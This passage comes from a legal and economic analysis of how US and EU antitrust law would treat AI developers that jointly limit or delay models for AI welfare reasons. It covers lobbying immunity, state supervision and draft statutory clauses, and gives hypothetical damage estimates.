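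*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. A small mining company alleged that a union and large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court held that their request was lawful and that the small company could not recover damages for the Secretary's decision. Four developers could therefore draft a welfare bill together, fund studies to support it, and testify for it in Congress.

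The protection covers only the request for legislation. Developers that begin observing the cap while Congress is still considering it have made an ordinary agreement subject to antitrust law. They also cannot use a lobbying meeting to exchange launch dates that the bill does not require them to discuss. Under *Allied Tube*, manipulating a private standards body is not protected lobbying either.

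A company also loses the protection if it uses a government procedure to harm a competitor and doesn't care about the outcome. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), truckers allegedly opposed their rivals' license applications with or without grounds. Developers could face the same accusation if they repeatedly filed baseless petitions asking a regulator to investigate a competitor's model for distress.

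### Joint rules under government supervision

Some laws leave part of the decision to the companies. Whether those companies are protected depends on how closely the government controls the result.

The doctrine for state laws began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a California program that limited raisin sales. Growers could propose limits, a state commission reviewed them, and the growers then voted. Under the program for the 1940 crop, each grower could freely sell only about 30% of their raisins. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, because the state had adopted the program and enforced it as an act of government. A state could presumably impose a cap on running AI models in the same way.

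*California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) set two conditions for private companies that rely on this protection. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California met only the first condition. It required wine merchants to sell at prices set by producers or wholesalers, but it did not control those prices or check whether they were reasonable.

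In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the second condition to a state agency. Practicing dentists held six of the board's eight seats. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 official letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and the newcomers left the market. The Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates needs active supervision, even if the state designates it a state agency.

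Supervision means an official who does not compete in the market reviews the substance of each decision and can veto or change it. The official must actually use this power. If California created an AI welfare board and gave most of its seats to developers, those developers could be liable for the board's cap unless a state official had examined the evidence and approved the number.

The Constitution places a similar limit on federal law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Congress can take advice from the four signatories, but a federal agency has to make the final decision.

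Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law by implication. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors alleged that ten leading investment banks had conspired to make buyers of newly issued shares pay inflated commissions and buy more shares later. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because securities law was "clearly incompatible" with the lawsuit. It reasoned that the securities regulator had authority over the conduct and was using it, that antitrust courts might impose conflicting standards, and that the conduct was central to the market the regulator oversaw.

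Developers could not rely on *Credit Suisse* to avoid antitrust liability merely because Congress had created an AI regulator. The regulator would need authority over joint welfare rules and would have to exercise it. Congress could also rule out this defense by stating that the antitrust laws still apply, as it did for telephone companies in 1996.

### Compulsion under European law

In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 101 does not apply when national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes any possibility of competing. Article 101 still applies if the law merely encourages the conduct, or if it leaves some room to compete and the companies give that up by agreement. The UK's Competition Act similarly excludes agreements to the extent that companies make them to comply with a legal requirement.

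A national law that forces companies into a cartel may breach EU law. Italy once required its match producers to belong to a consortium that divided production among them. In 2003 the Court of Justice held, in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi*, that a competition authority must disregard such a law. The authority cannot fine the companies for conduct the law required, but it can fine them if they continue after its decision becomes final. A member state that wanted the limits in clause 6 would do better to set each developer's limit itself than to order the developers to negotiate them.

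### The inquiry into four carmakers

The Justice Department's inquiry into four carmakers shows the risk companies face when they jointly go beyond what the law requires. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted emissions terms from California that were stricter than the federal standards President Trump was planning. The announcement had one signature block for all four companies and included the words "we all agree".

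In a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) said it opened an inquiry into the arrangement that August because the carmakers seemed to have made an agreement with each other. It closed the inquiry after finding that each had only made a separate agreement with California. The department added that an agreement among the four could have violated antitrust law, even if the state had taken part and no matter how popular the agreement's aims were.

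The letter quotes a 1940 Supreme Court decision against oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support prices. The Court said that government employees might have "winked at" the companies' programs, but that Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and no other method would suffice. A statute that merely encouraged developers to adopt a joint cap would therefore not protect them from antitrust liability unless it also expressly exempted them.

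Democrats accused the administration of using the inquiry to punish companies that had sided with California, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a sham, according to the Associated Press' *Administration ends antitrust probe of 4 automakers, Calif*. A senior Justice Department official denied any political motive. Whatever the motive, the joint announcement had given the Department a reason to investigate. If California offered welfare terms to AI companies, developers could avoid giving the Department a similar reason by each negotiating separately, signing its own document and accepting the terms without making them conditional on anyone else's signature.

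### No law requires AI welfare measures yet

No enacted or pending law seems to impose duties on developers for the sake of AI systems themselves. State legislatures have taken up other AI questions. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills affecting employers, advertisers, online platforms, healthcare providers and AI developers, among others. By mid-September, California's governor had signed several on chatbots and independent audits. These bills appear to protect people from AI.

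Legislators who have considered the status of AI have mostly tried to limit it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky legislator plans a similar bill, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Such laws do not rule out welfare duties, since farm animals are not legal persons either, but they suggest that a welfare bill would have little support.

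In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The published descriptions mention no duty towards the models.

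The proposals could still help supporters of AI welfare, because a regulator with the staff to test models and the power to stop a release could also administer a welfare test if Congress later added one. Without that amendment, the regulator probably could not block a model merely because it seemed to be suffering, since a suffering model need not be dangerous to anyone.

### The costs of a mandate

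A mandate takes time. Proposition 12 passed in 2018, the Supreme Court ruled on its pork provisions in 2023, and opponents were still challenging it in court in 2026. Developers retire models much faster than that, so a law written for one generation of models might first apply to a later one.

Large companies may also shape the law to suit themselves. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. The signatories could ask for a mandatory welfare assessment that small firms could not afford. Because lobbying is protected, a rival harmed by the resulting law would usually have no antitrust claim.

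The unsettled science is a more serious difficulty. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. If they are right, a cap would deprive customers of a useful service without benefiting the models. A legislature could let an agency choose and revise the test instead of fixing one in the statute, but no validated test exists. Lawmakers could also write the opposite view into law by forbidding developers to train models that express feelings, a practice Suleyman would like the industry to give up voluntarily.

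State laws may conflict or have little effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year and describes increasingly fragmented requirements. Suppose 6 million of the market's 50 million subscribers live in California, and only California imposes a cap, which cuts subscriptions there by 10%. The cap removes 600,000 subscriptions, or 1.2% of the market, and developers can use the freed computers for customers in other states. A federal law would prevent this but would also stop states from trying better rules. The three December proposals, however, would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the September draft.

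### Clauses 6 and 7 as statutory duties

The following wording would turn the cap and the halt into duties that each developer owes separately:

> Clause 6. The agency may limit how much each developer runs a listed model. It must publish evidence that running the model harms it, and apply the same percentage limit to every developer that serves US customers. Each limit expires after 12 months unless the agency renews it on new evidence. Clause 7. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the agency the model's result on the official welfare test. If the model passes the indicator, the developer must wait until the agency approves the release or 90 days go by. One developer's result does not affect another developer's duties.

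The agency chooses the limit and the indicator, so the developers have nothing to negotiate. Under the private version, one developer's test result could stop a competitor's release. The last sentence of clause 7 prevents this.

The table compares the antitrust exposure, using the earlier assumptions about price and demand. The figures are trebled damages.

| Who decides | Is there an agreement? | Possible exposure |
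|---|---|---|
| The signatories agree on a 10% cap | Yes | $1.26 billion for each year |
| The signatories agree on a halt that delays an improvement by three months | Yes | $720 million |
| The agency imposes the cap or the halt | No | None for obeying |
| The law sets a 5% cap, and the signatories agree to cut the market by 10% | Yes, for the additional cut | $639 million for each year |
| The law lets a board of developers set the 10% cap without review | Probably | About $1.3 billion for each year |

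In the fourth case, the law raises the price from $20 to $20.50, and nobody can recover that increase. The signatories' agreement adds another 50 cents a month, which their 35.5 million remaining subscribers pay for 12 months. The total overcharge from the agreement is $213 million before trebling.

Customers would lose $570 million a year under the statutory cap, the same as under the private one when outside firms do not expand, but they could not sue for the loss. The signatories would do better under the statute because it limits every firm, so each signatory keeps 9 million subscribers instead of 8.75 million. At a monthly margin of $6 per subscriber, each earns $54 million a month, compared with $50 million without any cap. The four together gain $192 million a year, $72 million more than under the private agreement, and they can lawfully lobby for the statute.

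Congress could remove this incentive by taxing subscriptions instead of limiting them. A tax of $1 a month, if developers passed all of it on, would also raise the price to $21 and reduce the market to 45 million subscribers. The government would collect $540 million a year. Each signatory's monthly earnings would fall from $50 million to $45 million, so any continued support for the rule from developers would be more credible.

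Litigation would still be possible under the statute. A developer that exceeded its limit would face whatever penalty Congress had set, and one that objected to the limit could challenge it in court. A judge would then ask whether the agency had considered the evidence and reasonably explained its decision. The agency, rather than the signatories, would have to defend the choice of welfare test.
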